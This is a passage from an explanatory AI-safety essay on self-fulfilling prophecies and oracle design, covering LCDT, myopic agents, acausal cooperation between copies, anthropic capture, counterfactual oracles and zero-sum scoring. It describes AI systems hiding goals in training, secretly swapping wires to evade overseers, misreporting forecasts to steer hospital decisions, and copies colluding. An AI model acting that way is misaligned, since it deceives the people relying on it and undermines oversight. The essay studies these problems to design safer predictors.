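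Designers could give the agent a prior that it does nothing after its present act. It would then have no reason to start the factory. But it would also have no reason to look something up before answering a question, because looking it up is useful only if the agent goes on to answer. Shimi replied that an imitator can still reason carefully about the people it imitates, but agreed that this prior is a problem for agents that have to plan for themselves.

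An agent can also change the effect of a person's decision without changing the decision itself. In Collman's example, someone is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent secretly swaps the wires. She presses the same button she would have pressed anyway, so LCDT allows the agent to count on her doing so, and she gets the opposite of what she wanted. Shimi first thought that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could catch it in training. Collman replied that it would have no reason to reveal the swap either. If developers keep correcting the swaps they notice, they may end up with an agent that makes only swaps they don't notice.

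An oracle that can only publish a number has few ways to rewire anything, which makes LCDT more promising for oracles than for robots. But other people's programs can still give an oracle an incentive to choose a particular output. Another commenter on the post imagined someone running 1,000 simulations of an agent that follows LCDT, with a simple program that rewards each simulated agent for a particular act. The program isn't an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut the causal link between the act and the reward. If the real agent can't tell whether it is one of the simulations, it may perform the act in case it is.

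## How can acausal influence return between copies and repeated predictions?

A myopic predictor cares only about the score of its current prediction, so it seems to have no reason to manipulate anyone for the sake of later ones. If the letter-sorting program had been myopic, for example, it wouldn't have got the first three letters wrong to earn more on the fourth. But *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes several situations in which an agent that cares only about the present still acts as if it were planning ahead.

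### A button that costs the next agent 10

In Xu and Hubinger's main example, a different agent acts in each episode, a self-contained round for which the agent receives a reward. Each agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing adds 1 to the agent's own reward and subtracts 10 from the next agent's. Xu and Hubinger want to build agents that reliably press. Leaving the button alone means giving up reward now for more reward later, which is also what an AI system does if it behaves well in training only to get what it wants afterwards.

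An agent's reward depends on its own choice and on its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns, so an agent that follows CDT presses. But the agents may reason so similarly that each one's choice is evidence about its predecessor's. If they choose alike with probability r, then under EDT

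V(press) = 1 − 10r
V(refrain) = −10 (1 − r)

Refraining is better if r is above 55%. If the agents always choose alike, refraining is worth 0 and pressing is worth −9. The agent refrains because doing so is a sign that its predecessor spared it, not because it cares about sparing its successor.

A sister who follows EDT reasons the same way when she pays the roofer. Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning "superrationality".

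Whether the agents cooperate also depends on what they know. If they all know their place in the series, the first presses because it knows it has no predecessor. The second can foresee this and presses too, and later agents may press for the same reason. An EDT agent that has already seen whether it lost 10 will also press, since its choice gives it no new evidence about its predecessor. An FDT agent in the same position may still refrain, just as FDT recommends taking one box when both boxes are transparent.

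In AI training, the reward at stake could be the system's own survival. If a system openly pursues its goals, training may change it so much that those goals disappear. Hiding its goals protects only its successors, but the system may take its choice to hide them as evidence that its predecessors also hid theirs and so protected it.

### Predictors that help one another

Predictors can face the same kind of choice. Suppose that in the petrol example drivers take a week to react, so a forecast of p for one weekend makes the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p the following weekend. A forecast then has no effect on the outcome it predicts. If every forecast is honest, they settle at 40%.

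Suppose each weekend's predictor decides, before looking at the data, whether to report the chance it calculates or announce 0% regardless. The table shows its expected quadratic loss, where lower is better.

| | Last weekend's forecast was an honest 40% | Last weekend's forecast was 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortage now | 40% | 20% |
| Loss if it reports honestly | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Loss if it announces 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

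A myopic predictor that follows CDT reports honestly, because it can't change last weekend's forecast and honesty gives a lower loss in either column. A myopic predictor that expects its predecessors to have decided as it does compares a loss of 0.24 for honesty with 0.20 for announcing 0%, so it announces 0%. Honesty would still give it a lower loss for any fixed forecast last weekend, but predictors that reason this way make the shortages easier to predict for one another.

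This is the same false forecast that scored best when drivers reacted at once. Myopia and the delay had removed the incentive to publish it, but the similarity between the predictors restores that incentive.

The predictors have to be more alike than the agents with the button, because each gains less from the others' help relative to what it loses by helping. With these numbers, announcing 0% is better only if there is more than about an 86% chance that the previous predictor made the same decision.

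Hudson and Treutlein expect causal oracles to make obvious self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments, and acausal ones to manipulate events more subtly over long periods. They think the danger is greatest when an oracle expects more questions before its first answer resolves. Later copies of the oracle can then use their answers to help make the first answer come true.

A related problem could arise in recursive forecasting, which Arun proposes as a way to get long-range forecasts from AI models that care only about near-term rewards. In August, the developers ask a model what it will say in September about what it will say in October about November's election. They score each forecast against the next one, and only the last against the election result. If every forecast were 50%, all but the last would be perfectly accurate.

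A model that reasons causally would break this arrangement at the last step, where honesty is rewarded, and earlier models that foresaw this would try to predict the honest answer. Arun thinks models might still learn to collude with their future instances, but is unsure how serious the risk is. A model that repeatedly answers one question has few ways to shape the world, unless its answers are very influential.

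### Not knowing which copy one is

An agent that follows CDT ignores what its choice reveals about its predecessors, but it can still behave in similar ways if it doesn't know where or when it is. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 but takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000, including the one that presses if it is that late in the series. An agent that thinks it is past step 1,000 with probability d expects pressing to change its own reward by

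1 − 10d

The agent therefore refrains from pressing if d is above 10%. This involves no correlation between agents, because if the agent is past that step, pressing causes its own loss.

The same uncertainty can make CDT recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the chooser, and she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box. If she is the real person, taking both boxes gains her an extra $1,000. As long as she cares about the real person's winnings either way, CDT recommends taking one box if her probability of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. This reason for one-boxing doesn't apply if the predictor uses a brain scan instead of a simulation.

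Xu and Hubinger show the effect in a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic agents, Alice and Bob. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Defecting is better for Alice if Bob cooperates and makes no difference if he defects. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions get swapped, so that Alice receives the payoff she would have had if she had done what Bob did and he had done what she did. If she defects and he cooperates, she gets 2 without a swap and −1 with one, an average of 0.5. The other cells work the same way:

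| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Alice and Bob now each do better by cooperating, whatever the other does, because each risks being the victim of their own defection. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know which position in society they will occupy.

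The result doesn't depend on the tie in the first table. If the payoff for mutual defection were 0 instead of −1, defecting would be strictly better without swaps, but cooperating would still be better whenever the chance of a swap was above one in three.

An AI forecaster could be uncertain about who is running it. A future AI system could run many copies of the forecaster and reward those that give a certain false answer, as the program did when it rewarded 1,000 simulated LCDT agents for a particular act. CDT doesn't protect it either, because if the forecaster is one of the copies, its answer causes the reward. AI safety researchers call this "anthropic capture", after anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about where in the world one is.

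The threat works only if the forecaster expects someone to run such copies and cares about rewards from whoever is running it. Mallen (2026) raised the general question in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Later that year, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warned that AIs that mainly seek things like reward or deployment might respond to incentives from outsiders who never break into the AI project.

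### A predictor that doesn't recognise itself

A predictor that doesn't represent its own existence might avoid these problems. Hudson and Treutlein think it would be safer than a predictor that does represent its own existence but has the goal of predicting some other world. However, it would be hard to build, because developers would have to find and remove the model's representation of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it couldn't infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

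Even a predictor without a model of itself may have a model of the world that includes a forecasting system whose forecasts usually come true. Suppose the newspaper asks such a predictor for the probability of a bank run. The predictor drafts a story about the coming month and revises it until it is consistent. In the first draft, the forecasting system announces 70%, and depositors' reactions make the probability of a run 71.8%. Because the predictor treats the system as reliable, it changes the announcement to 71.8% and works out the reaction again. It repeats this until the announced probability and the resulting probability are both 90%, the only value at which they match.

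The predictor then answers 90%, and the newspaper prints it. The forecasting system in the story was the predictor itself, so depositors now react as they did in the story. The predictor never compared the effects of different answers, but it still produced a self-fulfilling prophecy. As with the prior in LCDT, the starting point determines which fixed point the predictor reaches. Since all the revisions happen before the predictor publishes anything, nobody would see the forecasts move towards a fixed point.

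A predictor might also simulate the forecasting system in detail without identifying it as itself. The simulated system then simulates another, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and gives no forecast. Suppose that the chance of a petrol shortage is 20% without a forecast, and that drivers react to forecasts at once. The next system out predicts 20%. The one after that predicts the result of announcing 20%, which is 30%, and the following ones predict 35% and 37.5%, approaching the fixed point of 40%. With the footballer who dislikes being predictable, the forecasts never converge, so the published one depends on how many levels of simulation the computer can run.

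A predictor may not reach a fixed point if it never adjusts its account of the forecast to fit its account of the outcome. But removing a predictor's information about itself isn't enough to prevent a fixed point, because two such predictors can reach one by reading each other's answers. Making a predictor myopic isn't enough either.

### Decision theories that refuse deals

Xu and Hubinger suggest that most of the problems with myopic agents arise because the agents are "too smart". They propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" with five properties, some of which CDT already has:

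| An agent with this theory | Does CDT ensure this? |
|---|---|
| Defects against copies of itself and takes both of Newcomb's boxes | Yes |
| Cheats on acausal deals and can't commit itself in advance | Yes |
| Never wonders which copy it is, or where or when it is | Perhaps |
| Refuses counterfactual muggings | Yes |
| Never turns itself into, or builds, an agent without these properties | No |

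A counterfactual mugging asks an agent to pay for a benefit that depended on someone predicting it would pay. In Xu and Hubinger's version, an agent can press STOP, which gives it 1 and ends the series, or DEFERENCE, which gives it −1 and the previous agent 10. The previous agent may have let this agent exist only because it predicted that this agent would defer. A CDT agent presses STOP because it already exists. An FDT agent may defer, since agents that would press STOP are less likely to exist. A CDT agent might also defer if it thought it could be the simulation the previous agent used to make its prediction.

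CDT lacks the last property for the same reason that a follower of CDT would commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor acts. Becoming an agent that keeps deals can cause others to treat it better. Strict myopia weakens the incentive to become such an agent, because most of the benefits would come in later episodes. But if someone is about to read the agent's code and respond within the present episode, even a myopic agent may gain by changing its code. LCDT removes this incentive, but it doesn't stop the agent from wondering whether it is a simulation.

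An oracle that follows CDT can also be drawn into a deal by an oracle that follows a different theory. Suppose two oracles know each other's code, and each can send an honest or a manipulative message. A manipulative message arranges events so that the other oracle earns more if that oracle also sent a manipulative message. If the other oracle is going to be honest, a CDT oracle does best by being honest too. But if the other follows FDT and commits to manipulation, the CDT oracle does better by manipulating as well.

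Stuart Armstrong, whose work on the second property Xu and Hubinger cite, designed a rule that makes oracles refuse such deals. The oracle chooses in two steps:

1. It assumes that it and everything that reasons like it or simulates it will produce some harmless default answer, and works out how everyone else would act in that case.
2. It holds those acts fixed and picks its own best answer using CDT.

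In the example, an FDT oracle that foresees this gains nothing from manipulation, because its message doesn't influence what the first oracle assumes. It sends an honest message, and the first oracle then does best by being honest too. In the button case, an agent that follows the rule presses the button regardless of whether the default is to press or to refrain. Either default fixes what the agent assumes about its predecessor, and pressing then earns it 1 more.

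Armstrong accepts that this rule has a drawback, which is that the oracle reasons as if others were responding to its default answer when they may be responding to the one it actually gives. Another agent could also exploit the rule by pretending that it will be manipulative no matter what happens, or by building a machine that really will be. To resist this, the oracle has to notice that someone chose to make such a commitment in order to influence it. The rule is also unstable, since an agent that follows it would want to build a successor that doesn't. And it fails if the oracle doesn't know which copy it is, because the oracle may then ask what would be best for all its copies to do.

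### Can designers instil these limits?

One commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post thought that making AI systems follow such a theory would be about as hard as giving them good aims. In the commenter's view, a system that never wonders which copy it is could still be certain that it is in a simulation. It would need a much more specific belief, such as that it is on a planet where life arose naturally and that no other intelligence arranged its surroundings. Xu and Hubinger mention a design by Cohen and colleagues in which an agent plans using only its most probable model of the world. The commenter replied that this doesn't help if that model is of a simulation.

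Some of the limits may be easier to instil through training than good aims. Redwood Research (2026) argues that a system that seeks reward on the present episode will probably follow CDT, because cooperating with other episodes would mean giving up some of its own reward, and training would discourage this. A later comment on Xu and Hubinger's post similarly argues that the usual training methods reward defecting against copies and refusing counterfactual muggings, provided training includes such situations.

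This depends on what the training compares. After the same history, an agent that presses the button earns 1 more than one that refrains, so a method that adjusts each choice by its own episode's reward favours pressing. But over many episodes, agents that always refrain average 0 per episode and agents that always press average about −9, so a method that keeps the models with the best overall record would favour refraining. The later comment makes the same point about population-based training, in which developers train many models and copy the most successful.

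Training on historical records doesn't favour either causal or acausal oracles, though Hudson and Treutlein hope that oracles trained this way will turn out to be causal. The recorded outcomes are the same whatever the oracle predicts, so an acausal oracle would give the same answers as a causal one until it met a situation where it could benefit from cooperating with its copies.

It is less clear whether training would stop a forecaster from trying to please the future owners of its copies. Arun thinks it might, because a forecaster that gave the answers those owners wanted would lose reward in training, although the loss might be too small to matter. The later comment is more pessimistic, because the owners could reward the same answers that the developers reward in training. The forecaster would then give the same answers in training whether it was trying to please the developers or the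 owners, so training would have nothing to correct.

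## Can a question be asked so that influencing the world earns nothing?

LCDT and Armstrong's rule for refusing deals both change how a predictor makes decisions, and it isn't clear that designers could train a system to follow either. It may be easier to keep the predictor's decision theory and change the question or the scoring rule.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. To get such predictions, they reward the oracle only for answers that really do go unread:

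1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it. They call this an erasure, and it happens rarely, say once in 100 questions.
2. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward therefore depends only on what happens after an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't affect that outcome.

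In the petrol example, a published forecast of p makes the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p, and the chance is 20% if nobody reads a forecast. With erasures once in 100 questions, the oracle's expected quadratic loss is

0.01 × [(p − 0.2)² + 0.16]

This is lowest at p = 20%. Making erasures rarer shrinks the whole expression but doesn't change the best answer. If the website scored published forecasts instead, the same predictor would announce 0%.

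But 99 times in 100, the website publishes the forecast of 20%, and the chance of a shortage rises to 30%. The oracle's answer is honest but 10 percentage points too low for the people who read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same pattern when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies made 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read them, each company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of its forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company then makes 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

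*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the causal graph, one for the actual world and one for a world in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's score depends only on the second copy, so no path runs from its answer through the actual world to its score. Unlike LCDT, the design doesn't require anyone to label the agents in the graph, because erasure hides a forecast from a trading program just as it does from a driver.

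Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that their own response will make false. For example, an official who learns that a shortage is likely if nobody acts can send more tankers, and she doesn't mind if this makes the forecast wrong.

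With this design, people lose every answer they use for scoring. If one answer in 100 is erased, the oracle has to answer about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores. Someone also has to produce the outcome after an erasure. For example, doctors who ask whether a treatment will work have to test it even if they never see the prediction. In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people never lose an answer, but they also can't compare a hidden answer with what happened.

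### How hidden answers get out

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn people not to ask again after an answer is erased, though they will be tempted to. Suppose that after each erasure, the website's editors put the same question to a second oracle and publish its answer. The first oracle's forecast is still hidden, but it now has to account for how drivers react to the second oracle's forecast. If the second oracle says 20%, the chance of a shortage is 30%, so the first oracle's best answer is 30%.

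If the editors keep asking identical oracles until they get an answer they can publish, drivers always read a forecast in the end. The oracles can then all give the same answer and be right only if that answer is 40%, the fixed point. For a bank run instead of a petrol shortage, the answer could be 10%, 60% or 90%.

Hudson and Treutlein add that the second question doesn't need the same wording, because answers to related questions can reveal the hidden answer. For instance, a published forecast of long queues at petrol stations suggests a high forecast for shortages. The editors could guard against this by using a single random draw for all related questions, so they get either every answer or none. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method allows this, because an oracle can receive the sum of its scores on several questions.

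Rival organisations may find it harder to share a random draw. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody reads its answer but people still read the other's.

Say that two websites publish petrol forecasts in the same way. When one website's forecast is missing, drivers react to the other's, and erasures are rare enough for each oracle to ignore the chance that both are missing. If the oracles announce a and b, their best answers are

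a = 0.2 + 0.5b
b = 0.2 + 0.5a

Both therefore announce 40%. Neither oracle gains by influencing drivers, since it earns nothing when drivers read its forecast. But the oracles still reach a fixed point by predicting the effects of each other's answers. In the bank-run example, they could settle on 90%.

Acausal reasoning makes this worse. Suppose one of the oracles follows EDT and is sure that the other will give the same answer. Giving the answer p is evidence that the other website has published p, so the oracle expects the chance of a shortage to be 0.2 + 0.5p even if its own forecast stays hidden. The calculation is then the same as for an ordinary public forecast, and the oracle's best answer is again 0%.

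A comment on the forum post *Oracle paper* raises a similar worry about oracles that want to escape human control. An oracle may treat its own dangerous answer as evidence that earlier oracles gave dangerous answers too, and so think it more likely that someone will free it before it shuts down.

Hudson and Treutlein consider having the oracle predict a world with no oracles. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they might build an oracle to get one. To rule that out, the oracle would have to predict a world in which building one is impossible. Such a world could be very different from ours, which limits what people can learn from it. Forecasts about a world without any AI systems might contain useful research, for example, but they wouldn't help anyone make policy about AI.

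Oracles are also hard to define, since trading programs and human commentators make influential predictions too. And nobody knows how to train such a predictor, because developers can't randomly make oracles impossible and observe the result, the way they can randomly hide an answer.

A more modest option is to have the oracle predict a world where it is replaced by a simple oracle that gives fixed probabilities. If the simple oracle always announces a 30% chance of a shortage, the real one answers 35%, the chance of a shortage after that announcement. This world is closer to the actual one, but someone has to choose the fixed probabilities, just as someone has to choose the prior in LCDT.

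### Does the answer describe the reader's world?

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question itself. A person who asks for a forecast knows she will read it, so the assumption that she never learns the answer is false. If her beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes what would happen if she never read it, rather than what will happen.

Armstrong concedes much of this in *Contest*, a post that offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. He says that a counterfactual oracle's answer may not mean anything real to us, because it is about a world we don't live in. He still expects people to get a surprising amount of use from such answers.

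How much the objection matters depends on the question. Reading a forecast of an eclipse doesn't affect the eclipse, so the answer is the same in both worlds. In the petrol example, an official deciding whether to send extra tankers wants to know the risk if nothing changes, so 20% is useful to her. But that figure misleads a driver deciding whether to fill up today, because he wants to know the risk now that everyone has read the forecast.

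Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and it is scored on what happens after people read its choice. The short list limits the harm the oracle can do but doesn't remove its incentive to influence the world. If people ask which of 20 stocks will do best, and investors rush to buy whichever one it names, the oracle does well by naming the stock whose price will rise most in response. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

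### Forecasts for each possible response

People can ask what would happen under each response instead of imagining that nobody responds. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler version of the Covid-19 example. If the forecast is above 50%, officials introduce social distancing, which prevents the wave. Otherwise they do nothing and the wave comes, so no single number is correct, as with the motorway forecast.

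Now suppose the forecaster gives two numbers, a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials choose distancing because its forecast is lower, and there is no wave. Both forecasts are correct. They influence what the officials do, but not what would happen under either policy. Climate scientists similarly forecast global temperatures under several pollution scenarios instead of guessing which one governments will choose.

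This works only if the forecast has no other way to affect the outcome. If residents also read the forecast and stay at home out of fear, the chance of a wave without distancing depends on the forecast itself.

Hidden information can also be a problem for conditional forecasts. Suppose officials weigh the forecast against private reports from hospitals. If they introduce distancing after a reassuring forecast, the hospital reports were probably alarming, so a wave is more likely than if they had introduced distancing after an alarming forecast. The chance of a wave given distancing therefore varies with the forecast, even though the forecast affects only the officials. Boeken and colleagues prove that a causal graph guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if, in that graph, the forecast is irrelevant to the outcome once the response is known.

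The descriptions of the responses also have to be detailed enough. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a diner asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what he would order. If a predictor says he won't enjoy a restaurant, he may go there anyway but order something cheap, and so enjoy it less. To prevent this, he has to ask about each dish.

For petrol, conditional forecasts would have to cover the reactions of thousands of drivers. A website could forecast the chance of a shortage if 10% or 30% of drivers fill up early, but a driver would still have to guess how many will. The method works best when one person or organisation reads the forecasts and chooses the response.

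### Misreporting the actions nobody takes

One such organisation is the hospital in the main example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, where an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Here too, no single forecast is correct. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor minimises its expected loss, at 0.13, by announcing exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

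The hospital could ask for two forecasts and choose whichever option has the lower predicted risk. This gives the predictor a new reason to lie:

| Forecast without extra care | Forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | Actual risk of death | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The predictor chooses the second pair because a 90% risk of death makes the outcome more predictable than a 20% risk does. Its forecast for extra care is badly wrong, but nobody receives extra care, so the error never counts against it. The hospital can check only the other forecast, which is perfectly accurate.

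In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this is a general problem. Suppose a decision maker relies on a single predictor and always takes the action with the best forecast. Then no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can always make the predictor reveal the best action and forecast it honestly. Under any such rule, the predictor can sometimes score higher by making the better action look bad, so that the decision maker takes a worse but more predictable one.

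A lie can also pay when it leads to a less predictable outcome. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager who must hire one of two developers. Experts earn money by improving on the existing forecasts of whether each developer would finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second, but one expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%.

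Under the quadratic rule, she expects to earn 0.01 by correcting the first forecast, but only if the manager hires the first developer. The second forecast is already correct, so she can't earn anything by improving it. She therefore raises the first forecast to 70% and lowers the second below that, and the manager hires the first developer, who is the worse of the two. She does this even though the first developer's result is harder to predict, because the rule pays her for adding information rather than for being right about an easy result.

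### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues remove these incentives by having the decision maker choose partly at random. She must give every action some chance of being chosen, and she divides each score by the probability she gave the action she took, so scores that follow rarely chosen actions get more weight.

Say that the hospital follows the better-looking forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. The predictor's expected loss is

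0.99 × (loss on the better-looking action / 0.99)
+ 0.01 × (loss on the other action / 0.01)

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two losses. Honest forecasts give 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If the predictor changes its forecast for extra care from 20% to 95%, the sum rises to about 0.81. The predictor no longer gains by changing the hospital's choice, because both forecasts count equally whichever action looks better.

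Chen and colleagues also prove that such a repair must give every action some chance of being chosen. If the hospital never gives extra care, two predictors that disagree only about what extra care would do expect the same payment for the same report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief.

For these patients, withholding extra care 1% of the time would cause about seven additional deaths per 1,000. The hospital could withhold care less often, but at one patient in 10,000, it would have to multiply the scores in those cases by 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible payments have no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. They also admit that decision makers can't credibly promise to do something they think is worse. A manager wants to hire the faster developer, and few hospitals would agree to withhold care they believe saves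 lives.

Another option is to reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a decision maker can find the best action by rewarding an expert in proportion to the decision maker's own utility. If the hospital gives the predictor one point per survivor, the predictor scores higher by getting the hospital to provide extra care. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy, so the predictor also has to forecast the chosen action honestly. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in utility between any two actions, or the predictor might accept a worse outcome to earn it.

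This rewards influence, so it is safe only if the hospital has chosen the right thing to reward. As Hudson points out, it is often hard to write down everything a decision maker wants, and an outcome could also change what she wants or how she reports it.

### Making predictors compete

Rubi Hudson's solution in *Joint Scoring Rules* uses at least two predictors. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so their rewards always sum to zero. With two predictors and the quadratic rule, the first receives the second's loss minus its own.

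Suppose that the hospital takes an action under which the true risk is q, and that the two predictors had forecast p₁ and p₂ for it. The first predictor's expected score is

[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)]
= (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term for unpredictability, q(1 − q), cancels out. If a predictor steers the hospital towards an outcome that is easier to forecast, its rival's task becomes easier by the same amount. The predictor also can't gain by making the outcome harder to forecast.

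The hospital still needs a way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, it considers only the most hopeful forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Two cases show why the predictors can't both mislead it for long:

- Suppose both say that the risk is 95% with extra care and 90% without it, so the hospital withholds care. If one of them changes its forecast for extra care to an honest 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest predictor beats its rival by about 0.56.
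- Suppose both say that the risk is 20% with extra care and only 10% without it, so the hospital again withholds care. If one of them changes the 10% to an honest 90%, the hospital still follows the other's 10%, and the honest predictor beats its rival by 0.64.

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing its own report. Hudson proves that honest reporting is always an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the hospital takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Hudson assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, that each cares only about its own score, and that the hospital sticks to its decision rule. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this result for every set of preferences a decision maker might have.

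The hospital never has to choose the worse action at random. If it wants honest forecasts for several actions, it can randomise among only those it finds acceptable. It could instead always choose an action on which the predictors disagree, which in theory makes them honest about everything. But in practice their forecasts would differ slightly for almost every action, so this rule would amount to choosing at random.

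The method can also handle long lists of actions. A decision maker can split the list in half, ask what would happen if she continued with each half, keep the better half, and repeat. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. She can do better by first asking a separate predictor which action she will choose, then comparing that action with all the rest.

### Tests in a simulated world

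Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors in a way that rewarded them for influencing this choice.

Without competition, the predictors became most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures, and the decision maker ended up better off.

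Hudson tried using an exact copy of the predictor as its rival, and also the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so that the two forecasts differed slightly. Both kinds of rival worked about equally well when training started from scratch.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to influence the decision maker. Competition with an exact copy reduced this behaviour about as much as removing the reward for it. Competition between slightly different versions reduced it faster and further, possibly because a predictor that is more accurate about an action gains if the decision maker takes it. The results are encouraging, but the predictors had nearly the same knowledge, and the simulated world was far simpler than a hospital.

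### Unequal knowledge and collusion

If one predictor has more information than the other, influencing the world can be rewarded again. Suppose that the first predictor has access to the true risks, but the second has no information and predicts 50% for both options. The hospital averages their forecasts. Hudson proves that averaging is safe when the two predictors are equally informed and the hospital maximises expected utility.

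| First predictor's forecast with extra care | Average with extra care | Average without it | Hospital's choice | First predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 35% | 70% | Extra care | 0.09 |
| 100% (false) | 75% | 70% | No extra care | 0.16 |

In both rows, the first predictor honestly forecasts a 90% risk without extra care. The second predictor's guess of 50% is further from 90% than from the 20% risk with extra care, so the first wins by more if the hospital withholds extra care. It therefore misreports the risk with extra care to get the hospital to withhold it, where its rival's forecast is less accurate. Hudson leaves open whether any method can guarantee honesty when predictors have different information.

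Collusion is less of a problem as long as the predictors want only high scores. Their scores always add up to zero, so no agreement can make them all better off. Cooperation can even help when there are three or more predictors, because one honest predictor alone may be unable to shift the average enough to change the decision. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging still works if groups of predictors can change their forecasts together, because all the others can then coordinate their forecasts to counter a liar.

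But zero-sum scoring gives no protection if both predictors want the same thing from the world. If they both want the hospital to withhold care, they can both say that the risk with care is 95%. Each then scores zero, as they would if both were honest. Their only incentive to break the agreement is the 0.56 that either could earn by doing so.

Developers could make the predictors' knowledge equal by using two copies of one model, but copies may find such an agreement easier to keep. A copy that follows CDT holds the other's forecast fixed, so it expects to gain by breaking the agreement. A copy that follows EDT and is sure the other will report the same numbers expects a score of zero whatever it reports. Its score gives it no reason to lie or to be honest, so even a slight preference about the patients could decide what it reports. Zero-sum scoring doesn't change the predictors' decision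 theory, but it works on exact copies only if they treat their forecasts as independent.

### Competition over a single public forecast

When nobody can list all the possible responses, a website can still use competition to score an ordinary public forecast. It publishes the first predictor's forecast p, shows it to the second predictor, and keeps the second's own forecast sealed until the outcome is known. If both know how drivers will react, the second predictor's best forecast is f(p). The first predictor's expected score is then

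−(p − f(p))²

This score is highest at a fixed point, where it is zero. In the petrol example, the first predictor announces 40% instead of 0%. The rival's sealed forecast serves the same purpose as the repeated outcomes in Boeken and colleagues' corrected loss, but it works even for an event that happens only once. As with that loss, all fixed points score the same, so the first predictor has no reason to choose the one that is best for the people affected.

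## Does training produce predictors that ignore their own influence?

A scoring rule determines which forecasts score best, but not what a predictor will aim for. Developers usually train an AI predictor by adjusting a model until its forecasts fit records of the past. Many different models would fit the same records, including some that would exploit their influence on the world and others that would ignore it.

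### What historical records leave open

Suppose the website trains its petrol predictor on records from before it published any forecasts. On weekends like the coming one, stations ran dry 20% of the time. The model could learn any of these rules:

| Rule | Forecast in training | Forecast once published | Chance of a shortage after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the chance if nobody reads the forecast | 20% | 20% | 30% |
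| Report a chance that is still correct after people read it | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Report whatever has the best expected score | 20% | 0% | 20% |

No forecast affected the shortages in the records, so all three rules give 20% in training, with an expected loss of 0.16. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the rules. Their forecasts differ only once the website starts publishing.

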